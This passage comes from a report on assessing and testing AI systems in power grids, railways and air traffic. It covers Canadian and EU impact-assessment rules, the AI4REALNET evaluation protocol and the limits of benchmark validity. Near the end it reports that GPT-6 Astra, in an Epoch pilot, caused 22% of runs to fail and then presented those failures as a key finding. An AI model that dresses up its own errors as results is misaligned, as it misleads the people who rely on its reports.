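The early sorting saves effort, but people outside the organisation mostly contribute after it, so a harm that only they know about may not count when assessors decide how closely to examine a system. The railway's assistant might seem low-risk to anyone who hasn't spoken to a Valley passenger. A few short interviews before the sorting would reduce this risk.

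### How Canada's scoring works

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* adds up points into two scores. The raw impact score measures risk and has a maximum of 169.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The mitigation score has a maximum of 77 points, with 10 for consultations and 67 for other measures, such as audit trails and ways to appeal. If a department gets at least 80% of these points (62 or more), the tool takes 15% off the raw impact score. Otherwise the raw score stays the same. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75% and Level IV to 100%. Higher levels have stricter requirements, for example on peer review and human involvement in decisions.

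A system with a raw score of 90, or 53%, is at Level III and stays there with up to 61 mitigation points. A 62nd point lowers its score to 76.5, or 45%, which moves it to Level II and can change which safeguards the department must adopt.

A department can reach 62 points without consulting anyone, because the other measures are worth up to 67. The consultation questions also cover discussions with colleagues and other partners, so even full marks on them don't prove that the people affected had much influence.

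A more serious problem is that the instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. That is cautious for mitigation questions, but on risk questions, a department that has never examined how its system affects disabled people could get a lower risk score than one that has looked and found a problem. Treating "unknown" as the highest-risk answer would give departments a reason to find out.

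The tool does well on timing and openness. Departments complete it at the start of design and again before the system goes live, then publish the final results. They must also update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes a system for managing a claims workload, with a raw impact score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a rating of Level I, so the department needed no peer review. The answers behind the rating are public, so readers can check whether it is too low.

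People outside government read the published assessments. World Privacy Forum researchers spoke to a Canadian immigration and refugee lawyer who uses them to understand the algorithms behind decisions that affect clients, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their report.

### Critical infrastructure and Article 27

Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must describe the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often. It must identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Article 27 doesn't require publication, but the Act separately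 requires public authorities to register a summary in an EU database.

The article's first sentence, as published in the European Commission's *Article 27*, exempts any high-risk system meant for the uses in point 2 of Annex III, one of the Act's lists of high-risk systems. As reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, point 2 covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The exception remains after an amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, which changed only the fourth and fifth paragraphs of Article 27, on data protection assessments and the template. The same regulation postponed the duty for other systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027.

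A grid company has no duty under Article 27 whether or not regulators classify its assistant as a safety component. If they do, the assistant is high-risk and has to meet the Act's other requirements, but the exception to Article 27 applies. If they don't, and the assistant doesn't belong to another high-risk category, Article 27 doesn't cover it.

Regulators may find it hard to distinguish high-risk systems from others. One high-risk example in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* is a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdowns. A system that detects such anomalies for a human operator to check is not high-risk, because it only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". The Commission also does not classify forecasts of grid imbalances as high-risk, though it acknowledges that errors in them can affect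 grid stability.

Article 27 wouldn't apply to the railway's assistant either. Annex III point 2 doesn't mention rail. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the directive on rail interoperability in Section B, and the few articles of the Act that apply to high-risk products under that section don't include Article 27. If the assistant only improved punctuality and its failure endangered nobody, it also wouldn't count as a safety component.

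The gap matters because infrastructure can affect people unequally even when nobody makes a formal decision about any of them. For example, a grid assistant that recommends which district to disconnect during a shortage might keep choosing one that has no hospital and is easy to switch off, even if many residents there depend on medical equipment at home. The assistant could meet every technical requirement, and Article 27 would not require anyone to find out who lives in the district.

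The exception may exist because lawmakers saw infrastructure mainly as a matter of physical safety. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) emphasises decisions such as who receives public benefits or asylum, where the effect on a person's rights is easier to see. According to Mantelero (2025), the Act also reflects a broader choice to move away from asking whether a system fits the values of the community where it will operate. Under a community-based approach, the district's residents could object to the assistant before anyone proved that it violated a particular right. A grid company or railway can still use HUDERIA or ISO/IEC 42005 voluntarily, and in most cases would need little more than the maps and customer records it already has.

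### Self-assessment, token consultation and unclear baselines

Under both Article 27 and the Canadian rules, the organisation that wants to use a system also assesses it. A railway that has already paid for an assistant has a reason to rate the harm to Valley as low. The deployer does know the setting best, which is the usual defence of this arrangement. An outside auditor wouldn't know which connection the village depends on. But a biased assessment is hard to detect when only the deployer has that knowledge, so someone else has to be able to check it.

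Canada relies on publication and, for higher levels, peer review. In the EU, the amended Act lets authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documents from the market surveillance authority when their work requires it. This is a weaker check than publication because an authority has to know there is something to request. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) criticises the rules on public access and warns that simplified assessments could contribute to a "tick box culture".

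Consultation can also be a formality. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, which explains the purpose of Article 27, says that deployers "could" involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. ENNHRI (2025), the network of European human rights institutions, considers this involvement essential and also wants a public consultation on the questionnaire template. *Proposing PaFRIA* offers a participatory version of the assessment, partly because the EU's AI Office had not yet produced the template.

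Consultation is slow, and the people who attend may not speak for the rest, as some organisations point out. These are good reasons to consult less about a system that orders office supplies, but they don't justify skipping consultation about one that decides whose train waits. A simple way to guard against token consultation is to publish what people asked for, what the organisation changed, and why it refused the rest. If Amsterdam had followed such a rule, its council would still not have got its way, but the city would have had to give its reasons before the pilot.

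Even a sincere assessment can be hard to interpret without something to compare the results with. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well Australia could cope with risks from advanced AI, using indicators of the country's vulnerability, its ability to respond to a shock and its longer-term preparation. They found it difficult to say whether Australia's results were adequate because they had no agreed ideal or comparable scores from other countries.

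A railway is in a better position, because it can compare its service with and without the assistant. *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* asks evaluators to describe the comparison group clearly and to understand what "business as usual" involved. The rise in Valley's average delay from 9 to 14 minutes isn't enough to blame the assistant, since track repairs might have begun in the same month. The railway could use the assistant only in alternate weeks. If Valley's average delay is 14 minutes with the assistant and 10 without it, the assistant accounts for about four of the five extra minutes and something else for the fifth. The railway has to plan this before the launch, while dispatchers can still do the work without the assistant.

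## How have such protocols been built for power grids, railways and air traffic?

A railway can compare weeks with and without an AI assistant only once it has good reason to believe the assistant is safe to use. Evidence of safety is hard to get for power grids, railways and air traffic. One overloaded power line can set off a chain of failures that ends in a large blackout, and nobody can cause a blackout on the live network to test an assistant. Real emergencies are too rare to provide much data. The operators are highly trained specialists, and few have time for experiments.

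Advice to power grid operators is useful only if it arrives in time to act on. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues explain in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* that every decision on a grid has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. Suppose a storm will reach an important line at 14:20. Switching equipment in a substation takes 4 minutes, so operators have to start by 14:16. Raising the output of a distant gas plant takes 15 minutes, so they have to start by 14:05. If an assistant recommends the gas plant at 14:08, an accuracy test might count the advice as correct, even though it came three minutes too late to use. Operators also need time to check the advice, so it has to arrive before the last time to decide.

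Railway dispatchers may have only minutes to respond to an accident, but up to a few hours to plan a diversion around a temporary obstruction. Air traffic supervisors have to react within minutes when a controller falls ill, but can plan for a known airspace closure an hour or two ahead. A protocol for any of these control rooms therefore has to measure how quickly the AI gives advice as well as how good that advice is.

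### AI4REALNET

*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) noted that there was no standard protocol for testing such assistants and suggested structured experiments with increasingly difficult tasks. AI4REALNET, the European project behind the perturbation study on the 14-bus grid, has since written a protocol that covers power grids, railways and air traffic.

The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of just under €4 million, according to Bessa (2026) in *AINETUS*. Ricardo Bessa coordinates it from INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute. Among the partners, RTE and TenneT operate power grids, Deutsche Bahn and the Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) operate railways, and NAV Portugal manages air traffic. The other partners include universities in Milan, Delft, Amsterdam, Linköping and Kassel, two Swiss universities of applied sciences, the research institutes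 Fraunhofer IEE and IRT SystemX, the company enliteAI and the Flatland Association.

Staff from the network operators helped define the scenarios in a joint workshop. They found that decisions in all three sectors involve many possible actions, uncertain forecasts, conflicting goals and several people who have to coordinate. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) report in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that criteria such as trust in the AI carry over between sectors, while impacts are largely specific to each one. A shared protocol can therefore use the same questions about operators in all three sectors, but it needs separate measures for overloaded lines, late trains and crowded airspace.

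One weakness is that the same consortium develops both the AI and the tests. The partners plan to release all their results as open-source software, which would at least let an outside team repeat the tests.

### Three simulators

The project tests its AI in three existing open-source simulators. Grid2Op calculates how power flows through a transmission network after each switching action or change in generation. Flatland represents a railway as a grid of square cells, with rules about which neighbouring cells a train can enter. BlueSky simulates air traffic.

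All three can present a task to an AI in the same mathematical form, the Markov decision process, which Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), in *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility*, set out in detail. At each step t, the AI observes the state of the network sₜ, chooses an action aₜ and receives a reward R(sₜ, aₜ). The network then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The AI's aim is to maximise the expected total reward over a run of H steps:

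J = E[R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_H, a_H)]

The common form lets evaluators use similar tools in each sector, such as the paired runs from the 14-bus study. A variant of the model covers cases where the AI observes only part of the true state, such as when a sensor freezes.

But the formula doesn't include the operator. A dispatcher tired after six hours of alarms will respond differently to the same recommendation, and the simulated state of the railway doesn't record tiredness. The project addresses this with InteractiveAI, a platform that connects the simulators to a screen showing operators the network, warnings and the AI's suggestions. According to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official progress report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the platform supports the project's tests of workload, trust and user experience.

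Using one platform in every sector makes results easier to compare, but a TenneT operator who does badly may be having trouble with the unfamiliar screen rather than with the AI. Evaluators can separate the two by having operators also work on the new screen with the AI's suggestions turned off.

The project has also published software that uses physiological data to estimate an operator's stress and cognitive performance in real time, without interrupting the operator with a questionnaire. However, the software relies on machine-learning models fitted to each person, so evaluators would have to validate it before using its output as evidence about another AI.

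### Three levels of human and AI control

Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish three ways to divide work between an operator and an AI. The last column of the table adds the test that each seems to need most.

| Level | What the AI does | What the operator does | Main thing to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted human control | Collects and combines information, and may suggest actions | Carries out every action | Whether operators reject bad advice |
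| Joint decision-making | Observes, decides and acts alongside the operator | Does the same, and learns from the AI as it learns from them | Whether each knows what the other is doing |
| Full AI control | Carries out simple, well-defined tasks by itself | Chooses and combines these tasks, and steps in after a fault | Whether operators can take back control |

GridOptions, which eight TenneT operators tried, offers only the first level. Leyli-abadi and colleagues think operators should explore more advanced levels only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable. They also reject a single division of labour for all tasks. For airspace, Mussi and colleagues describe an intermediate option called "management by consent", in which the AI acts once a person approves.

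In joint decision-making, the AI keeps learning from its operators, so the results of any test protocol go out of date. If a control room tests an assistant in March and the assistant then learns from three months of feedback, the March results no longer describe the assistant in use. The operators will have changed too. A control room could update the assistant only at fixed intervals and repeat a short set of tests each time, but the assistant would then learn more slowly.

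Full AI control makes handover harder to test. After a fault, operators must be able to control individual pieces of equipment again, which they may not have done for months. A drill the week after training would be too easy because they would still be in practice.

### Deliverable D4.1

The project's evaluation protocol is deliverable D4.1. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* describes it as the method and organisation for two validation campaigns, which are to produce all the project's evaluation results. The protocol contains 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. The project has six use cases across the three sectors, according to AI4REALNET's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, so there are two scenarios per use case on average.

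CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* describes a protocol that covers technical performance and scalability, robustness and safety, and the best balance between AI and humans.

| Group | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance and scalability | How well and how efficiently the AI does the task, and whether it copes with bigger networks | Increase in computing time when the number of trains doubles |
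| Robustness and safety | Performance during simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures, and recovery afterwards | Survival time under attack as a share of normal survival time |
| Balance between AI and human | Trust, workload, usability, collaboration, learning and long-term effects on staff | Share of wrong recommendations that operators reject |

The third group, which most distinguishes the protocol from an ordinary benchmark, covers long-term effects, such as whether operators keep their skills. A campaign lasting a few days can't measure these effects directly.

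Each sector also needs its own indicators. The next table turns the goals of Mussi and colleagues' use cases into simple measures.

| Sector | Indicator | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Loading after an outage | Highest flow on any line after the loss of any other single line, as a percentage of its limit |
| Power grid | Timely advice | Share of recommendations that leave the operator enough time to check them before the last time to decide |
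| Power grid | Emergency redispatch | Energy, in megawatt-hours, by which operators have to change power plants' output at short notice |
| Railway | Completion | Share of trains that reach their destination |
| Railway | Gap to the optimum | Total delay minus the lowest total delay that any plan could achieve |
| Air traffic | Overload | Flights per hour above a sector's capacity, summed over all sectors |
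| Air traffic | Extra flight time | Minutes added to flights compared with their planned routes |

If evaluators compared two identical assistants on all 62 indicators, testing each at the usual 5% level, they would expect about three "significant" differences by chance (62 × 0.05 = 3.1). They should therefore name a few main indicators for each scenario before the first campaign and treat the rest as exploratory. A difference that appears in both campaigns is much less likely to be due to chance, but this check is weaker if developers tune the AI to the same 12 scenarios in between.

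AI4REALNET doesn't appear to have published results from either campaign as of December 2026. The progress report for the year to September 2025 describes the protocol and several new algorithms but gives no campaign scores. In February 2026, Bessa told LF Energy, an open-source foundation, that the partners planned to integrate the power grid software at RTE in April, with further releases in September 2026 and March 2027. For now, the perturbation study and the GridOptions study are the clearest examples of how the project measures robustness and user experience, but each covers only a small part of the protocol. The numbers in the following use cases are therefore invented.

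### Congestion on a power grid

In the grid use case, an assistant recommends how to keep lines within their limits, and an operator decides. The operator has to consider both the present flows and what would happen if any one element failed (the N−1 condition).

Suppose line 1 carries 70 megawatts and has a limit of 100, while its neighbour, line 2, carries 60. If line 2 failed, 36 of its 60 megawatts would move to line 1, raising the flow there to 106 megawatts. The grid therefore isn't secure against the failure of line 2, even though nothing is overloaded yet.

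At 14:08, the assistant recommends a switching action that would lower the flow on line 1 to 58 megawatts. If line 2 then fails and the same 36 megawatts shift to line 1, it will carry 94 megawatts. The operator spends five minutes checking the advice and starts switching at 14:13. The action takes effect at 14:17, three minutes before the storm. The assistant passes this run because line 1's loading after a failure of line 2 would now be 94% instead of 106%, the advice was timely, and no power plant had to change its output.

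The testers then repeat the run with the sensor on line 1 frozen at 62 megawatts. The assistant calculates 62 + 36 = 98, concludes that the grid is secure and recommends nothing. The true figure is still 106, so the assistant fails. Averaging this result with the first one would be a mistake, because an operator who relies on the assistant gets no warning.

The developers could have the assistant act whenever the calculated loading exceeds 95%. It would respond at 98%, but it would also give more unnecessary advice on days when every sensor works. It would still miss a bigger error, such as a sensor frozen at 58, which gives a calculated loading of 94%. A third run should therefore test whether operators notice the frozen sensor themselves, with and without the assistant.

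Some assistants predict power flows with a fast machine-learning model instead of a full simulation, and that model also needs testing. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (2025) describes a competition on a regional grid with 30% renewable energy, similar to the mix expected soon in France. The organisers scored entries on machine-learning performance, physical compliance, industrial readiness and generalisation to unfamiliar situations, and the best entries outperformed traditional simulation methods. Physical compliance needs its own score because a model can have a small average error and still predict that more power leaves a substation than enters it. An assistant that plans with such a model might recommend an action that can't work.

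Full AI control of a large grid looks harder. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini et al., 2026) tested methods in which several AI agents share control of a grid. The agents struggled to coordinate with partial information, plan far ahead and respect hard physical limits. On this evidence, a grid company would be unwise to skip the first level of control.

### Rescheduling trains

Railways are exploring two ways to use AI to reschedule trains. In one, the AI detects problems, chooses new routes and times, and puts them into effect, while supervisors adjust settings such as which trains have priority. In the other, a dispatcher and the AI both propose solutions and check each other's.

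The scoring rules for a 2026 competition in the Flatland simulator are a good example of a complete technical evaluation for the automated version. Flatland's *Evaluation Metrics* gives each train a penalty for what goes wrong on its journey. Each time step of delay at the destination costs 1 point, and each step of lateness at an earlier stop costs 0.5. Missing a stop costs 50, failing to reach the destination costs at least 100, and a collision has a penalty factor of 250. The score for a scenario is:

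S = 1 + (1 / TN) × Σ max(Rᵢ, −T)

N is the number of trains, T is the maximum number of time steps, and Rᵢ is the total reward of train i, which is zero or negative. No train can lose more than T points, so the score lies between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means every train reached all its stops on time.

Suppose a scenario has 4 trains and 400 time steps. Controller X brings each train in 70 steps late, for a total of −280 and a score of 1 − 280/1,600 = 0.825. Controller Y runs three trains perfectly but causes a collision that brings a 250-point penalty for the fourth, and it still scores higher than X, at 1 − 250/1,600 = 0.844.

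No railway would accept that result, because the score counts a collision as 250 steps of delay, which a controller can offset with punctuality elsewhere. The cap lowers the penalty further in short scenarios. If T were 200, a train that collided could lose only 200 points, the same as a train that was 200 steps late.

This flaw isn't serious in a competition that compares algorithms in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt, but it would be if a railway used the score as evidence of safety. The railway should instead reject any controller that causes a collision, then use the score to compare the rest.

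The competition's only minimum has a different purpose, which is to save computing time on hopeless entries. The evaluation stops when fewer than 25% of the trains in a level of five scenarios reach their destinations, a threshold well below acceptable performance on a real railway.

The score also gives every train equal weight, however many passengers it carries. This would have protected the small Valley trains in the earlier example better than minimising passengers' total delay, but it could also delay 500 people to keep an empty train on time. Each rule favours some passengers over others, so the protocol should explain which one the railway chose and why.

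A competition entry can use up to 30 minutes for a scenario, but that total covers many separate decisions, so an entry could spend 20 minutes on one difficult junction and still finish in time. A dispatcher with an accident on the line needs an answer within minutes, so an evaluation for a control room should report the slowest decision as well as the total time.

To judge a delay, evaluators need to know how much of it was avoidable. Bessa describes a project method in which a slow algorithm, conflict-based search, calculates the optimal set of paths and a faster planner learns to produce similar ones. Evaluators could use the optimum as a baseline. If the optimum for a scenario is 200 steps of total delay and the AI produces 220, the AI is only 10% above the optimum, even though 220 might look poor beside the result from an easier scenario. However, conflict-based search becomes too slow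 on large networks, so evaluators would have to compare the AI with experienced dispatchers in the scenarios that matter most.

### Dividing the airspace

Air traffic managers divide the sky into sectors, each handled by a controller or small team. Supervisors split a busy sector or merge quiet ones, depending on traffic and the staff available. They currently do this using information from several separate platforms, without an integrated decision-support system. The AI in this use case predicts when the sectors need to change and either recommends a plan or implements it.

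Suppose two sectors, West and East, can each handle 40 flights an hour. The forecast for the next hour is 44 flights in West and 30 in East. The AI considers two plans. Plan A splits West into two sectors with 22 flights each, which requires a third team. Plan B moves the boundary so that West and East each have 37 flights, which two teams can manage.

| | Plan A: split West | Plan B: move the boundary |
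|---|---|---|
| Teams needed | 3 | 2 |
| Overload in normal conditions | 0 | 0 |
| Overload after the military activates its airspace | 0 | 5 flights an hour |

In normal conditions, Plan B is better because it does the same job with fewer people. But if the military activates part of the eastern airspace at short notice, East's capacity falls to 32 flights. Plan A still works because it leaves East with only 30 flights, but Plan B leaves it with 37, which is 5 too many.

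The verdict therefore depends on whether the scenario includes the closure and whether a third team is available. Without that team, Plan A is impossible, and an AI that recommends it has failed to account for the staffing limit. A fair test would repeat the scenario with and without the closure, and with two and three teams. The AI would pass if it chose a workable plan whenever one existed and clearly warned the supervisor when none did.

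Flights per hour also only roughly indicate how hard a sector is to control. Aircraft that cross paths or change height usually need more attention than the same number flying parallel routes. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe controllers' ability to monitor traffic as the main limit on airspace capacity. Controllers therefore need to work through the AI's plans in a simulator, where evaluators can measure the controllers' workload and count the conflicts that controllers notice late. These tests should include the minutes during which a sector changes, because controllers have to hand over aircraft to each other just when traffic is heaviest.

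### From ALTAI's questions to design requirements

Most questions in ALTAI, the European expert group's questionnaire, are about a system that already exists, when changing it may be expensive. AI4REALNET turns these questions into requirements that developers can use while they design the system.

*Continuous Assessment Driven Requirements Elicitation For Trustworthy AI Systems* (2025) demonstrates the method on a decision system for railway management. Assessors decide whether each ethical concern or risk is in scope now, relevant later or not relevant. They then write requirements that suit the system's technology readiness level, its position on a scale from basic research to proven use.

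One of ALTAI's questions is whether a system has a stop button. Hypothetically, a railway's developers could turn this into a requirement that dispatchers be able to cancel any AI plan within ten seconds and return to the last confirmed timetable. The indicator would be the share of drills in which dispatchers meet this requirement. The developers would leave a question about how passengers can complain until the railway prepares a trial with real trains.

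Sorting the questions spares a small research team from answering dozens that don't yet make sense, but the postponed ones may never be answered. Each postponed requirement should therefore be tied to a project stage, so that the project can't move to live trials until someone has dealt with it. A person outside the development team should also review the questions marked "not relevant", since these are dropped from the assessment altogether.

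When the project applied ALTAI to its own use cases, it concentrated on technical robustness and safety. Mussi and colleagues report that the systems must withstand cyberattacks, disrupted data and uncertainty in their own models, notify operators clearly, and allow a return to manual control. These conclusions are sensible but general. The next step, which is most of the work, is to decide how much disruption a system must withstand and how quickly people must be able to take over.

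### Risk as hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The project borrows its account of risk from natural disaster management. An earthquake is a hazard, the people and buildings in the area are the exposure, and weak walls make them vulnerable. The damage depends on all three, so a moderate earthquake under a badly built city can kill thousands of people even though a much stronger one would do little damage in an empty desert.

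Leyli-abadi and colleagues use the same three components for AI, because each offers a different way to lower the risk. For a grid assistant, the hazard could be wrong advice after a sensor fault. Exposure depends on how much of the network and how many hours of the day the assistant covers. Vulnerability depends on how well the control room copes, for instance whether it has spare sensors and operators who still practise working without the assistant.

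Suppose the assistant would give 20 dangerous recommendations a year if it covered the whole network. The company uses it on half the network, and operators miss 30% of dangerous recommendations, so about three a year would get through (20 × 0.5 × 0.3). Better training data might halve the 20, using the assistant in a smaller area might halve the share of the network it covers, and a clearer display might halve the share of dangerous recommendations that operators miss. Each change alone would reduce the number that get through to about 1.5 a year.

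This is useful because developers tend to look for solutions in the model, when a change in the control room may be cheaper. But the components can affect each other. If the company limits exposure by using the assistant only during storms, operators will have little practice with it and may miss more of its mistakes. The evaluators would then have to measure the miss rate again.

"Hazard" also means something different here than in system-theoretic process analysis, where it means a dangerous state of the whole system. A company that uses both methods should choose one definition for its reports.

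### Automated vehicles, aviation and US infrastructure

PRISSMA, a French research project on automated road vehicles, studied how to test and certify their AI. It combined simulation with tests in controlled environments and under real conditions. The physical tests let evaluators check the simulator's accuracy before they rely on it. If a shuttle stops in 12 metres in the simulator but takes 15 on a test track, the simulator underestimates braking distance.

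Grid operators and air traffic managers have no equivalent of a test track for a whole network. The closest substitute is to run the assistant on live data without showing staff its advice. This reveals what the assistant would have recommended, but not what would have happened if they had followed it. AI4REALNET therefore relies more on its simulators than PRISSMA did.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) pays more attention to how developers build an AI system. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning has three levels that resemble AI4REALNET's: assistance to humans, human-AI teaming and advanced automation. Applicants must define the conditions in which the system will operate, then show that they managed the data, training and verification properly. EASA calls this "learning assurance". In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness based on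 this work.

Records of careful training can show things that performance tests can't, such as whether the training data included winter storms. EASA's proposal covers the first two levels and doesn't yet extend to reinforcement learning, which AI4REALNET uses for many of its agents. A company seeking approval for a reinforcement-learning tool to divide airspace would have the kind of evidence found in D4.1, but no settled specification for assessing it.

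US guidance is mostly about the organisation using the AI. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published voluntary principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers and equipment that control physical processes. The agencies want operators to understand the AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

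The US principles cover whether a control room needs AI for the task at all, which AI4REALNET's indicators largely don't assess. If a conventional program can find the same switching action in two seconds, an assistant that scores well on all 62 indicators may still not be worth its added risks. Evaluators can check this by comparing the assistant with the best conventional tool in each scenario. But the principles provide no scenarios or measures for the comparison, so a company would still need something like D4.1.

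### Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some of this testing a legal matter. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and stop the system safely.

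A stop button meets only part of the law's oversight requirement. Oversight must also match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so an assistant for emergency switching should need stronger evidence than one that sorts maintenance reports. The law doesn't specify a test that gives operators deliberately bad advice, or the share of mistakes they have to catch.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must include the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups, and must withstand attempts to manipulate their training data or inputs. If a system keeps learning in use, developers must reduce the risk that its biased output becomes training data. This could easily happen when an operator and an AI make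 decisions together, because the operator's choices already reflect the AI's earlier advice.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in the electricity supply. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

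Articles 14 and 15 don't apply directly to products under the EU's rail interoperability rules. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rail rules, and it has a similar duty for aviation, including air traffic management. The three sectors in AI4REALNET could therefore face different legal tests for assistants that do very similar work.

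The technical details depend on harmonised standards. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, the system of a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. AESIA identifies prEN 18229-2 as the main reference for accuracy and robustness. In a guideline written before the July 2026 amendment, it described the standard as still in development. The first part of the same standard covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

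Until these standards are ready, a grid company's supplier has to choose its own tests and justify them. It could use AI4REALNET's scenarios and indicators as evidence, but using them wouldn't create a presumption of conformity. The supplier would also have to show that the simulated network resembles the one where the company will use the assistant.

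## Do good evaluation results predict good results in use?

A good test result may not predict how well the AI system will work in the grid company's control room next winter. The indicator may not measure the construct it is meant to measure, a repeat of the test may give a different result, or the result may hold only under test conditions, for example if the simulated network does not resemble the real one.

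In the test, assistant A's operators caught 80% of its wrong recommendations. If all the wrong recommendations were absurd, the 80% measures how well operators spot absurd advice, not how well they judge plausible advice. If another group of operators caught only 60%, the result depends too much on who took part. Even if the 80% is sound and repeatable, it may not hold on a night shift, when one tired person watches the whole network.

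### Construct validity, reliability and predictive validity

Construct validity is how well an indicator measures the quality it stands for. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) mentions a health-care algorithm that used patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs and enrolled too few Black patients. Such an algorithm can predict costs very accurately and still get needs wrong, because people who have trouble getting care cost less than equally ill people who get it.

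The reliability of a measurement is how closely repeated measurements agree. *How do you measure something that keeps changing?* (2026), an article from the Dutch research organisation TNO, gives two reasons why they may differ. A language model can answer the same question differently the second time, and five experts can have five different opinions about what a good answer is.

Chance also affects evaluation results. Suppose one version of an assistant gives good advice in 82% of 200 scenarios, and the next version does so in 85% of 200 others. The margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so the new version may be no better. Testing both versions on the same scenarios would usually narrow the margin. Running the same 200 scenarios ten times would average out the model's randomness but wouldn't add any new situations.

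To measure predictive validity, evaluators need results from tests and from later use, for several systems or sites. Measurement errors on either side make the link look weaker than it is:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the field measure)

Reliability here runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). If the true correlation is 0.8 and the two reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, evaluators will observe a correlation of about 0.52. With data from only ten control rooms, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.16 to 0.87, so they couldn't be sure that better test results go with better operation. Companies also introduce only the systems that did well in tests, which leaves few poor results to compare. A single grid company therefore can't establish predictive validity.

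### Evidence from office work, medical advice and a hospital

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has argued for testing AI on tasks that people regularly do at work and tracking how well it does them as models improve. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each model had its own workspace and Google account and received about the same context as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

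*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how AI models scored when Epoch judged their output by the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the AI, and the two leading models scored 65%. A round with newer models followed in November. The table compares the leaders' scores with their positions on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

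| Round | Model | Capabilities index | Epoch's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Roughly tied for first | 82% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Roughly tied for first | 65% |

In October, the models were level at work despite being three points apart on the index. The gap at work was 17 points in November, when their index scores were roughly equal. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard on any task. A place near the top of the index was therefore a poor guide to which model would do this work better, and did not guarantee that either would do it well enough. Large differences on benchmarks may still be informative. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, generally trail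 the best closed models on benchmarks, and in October they struggled even with well-defined tasks.

The 17-point gap is based on few tasks. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error would be about 20 points. The choice of tasks also affects the result. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and has partly automated that step. "None of the tasks" therefore doesn't count a task that AI could already do.

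A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements it met may be the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A manager would reject that report from an employee, however well the rest was written.

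Another test of professional work ranked the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, although they call it bad at software engineering. The two rankings don't contradict each other, since the tasks differ, but a grid company couldn't use either to choose a model for its control room.

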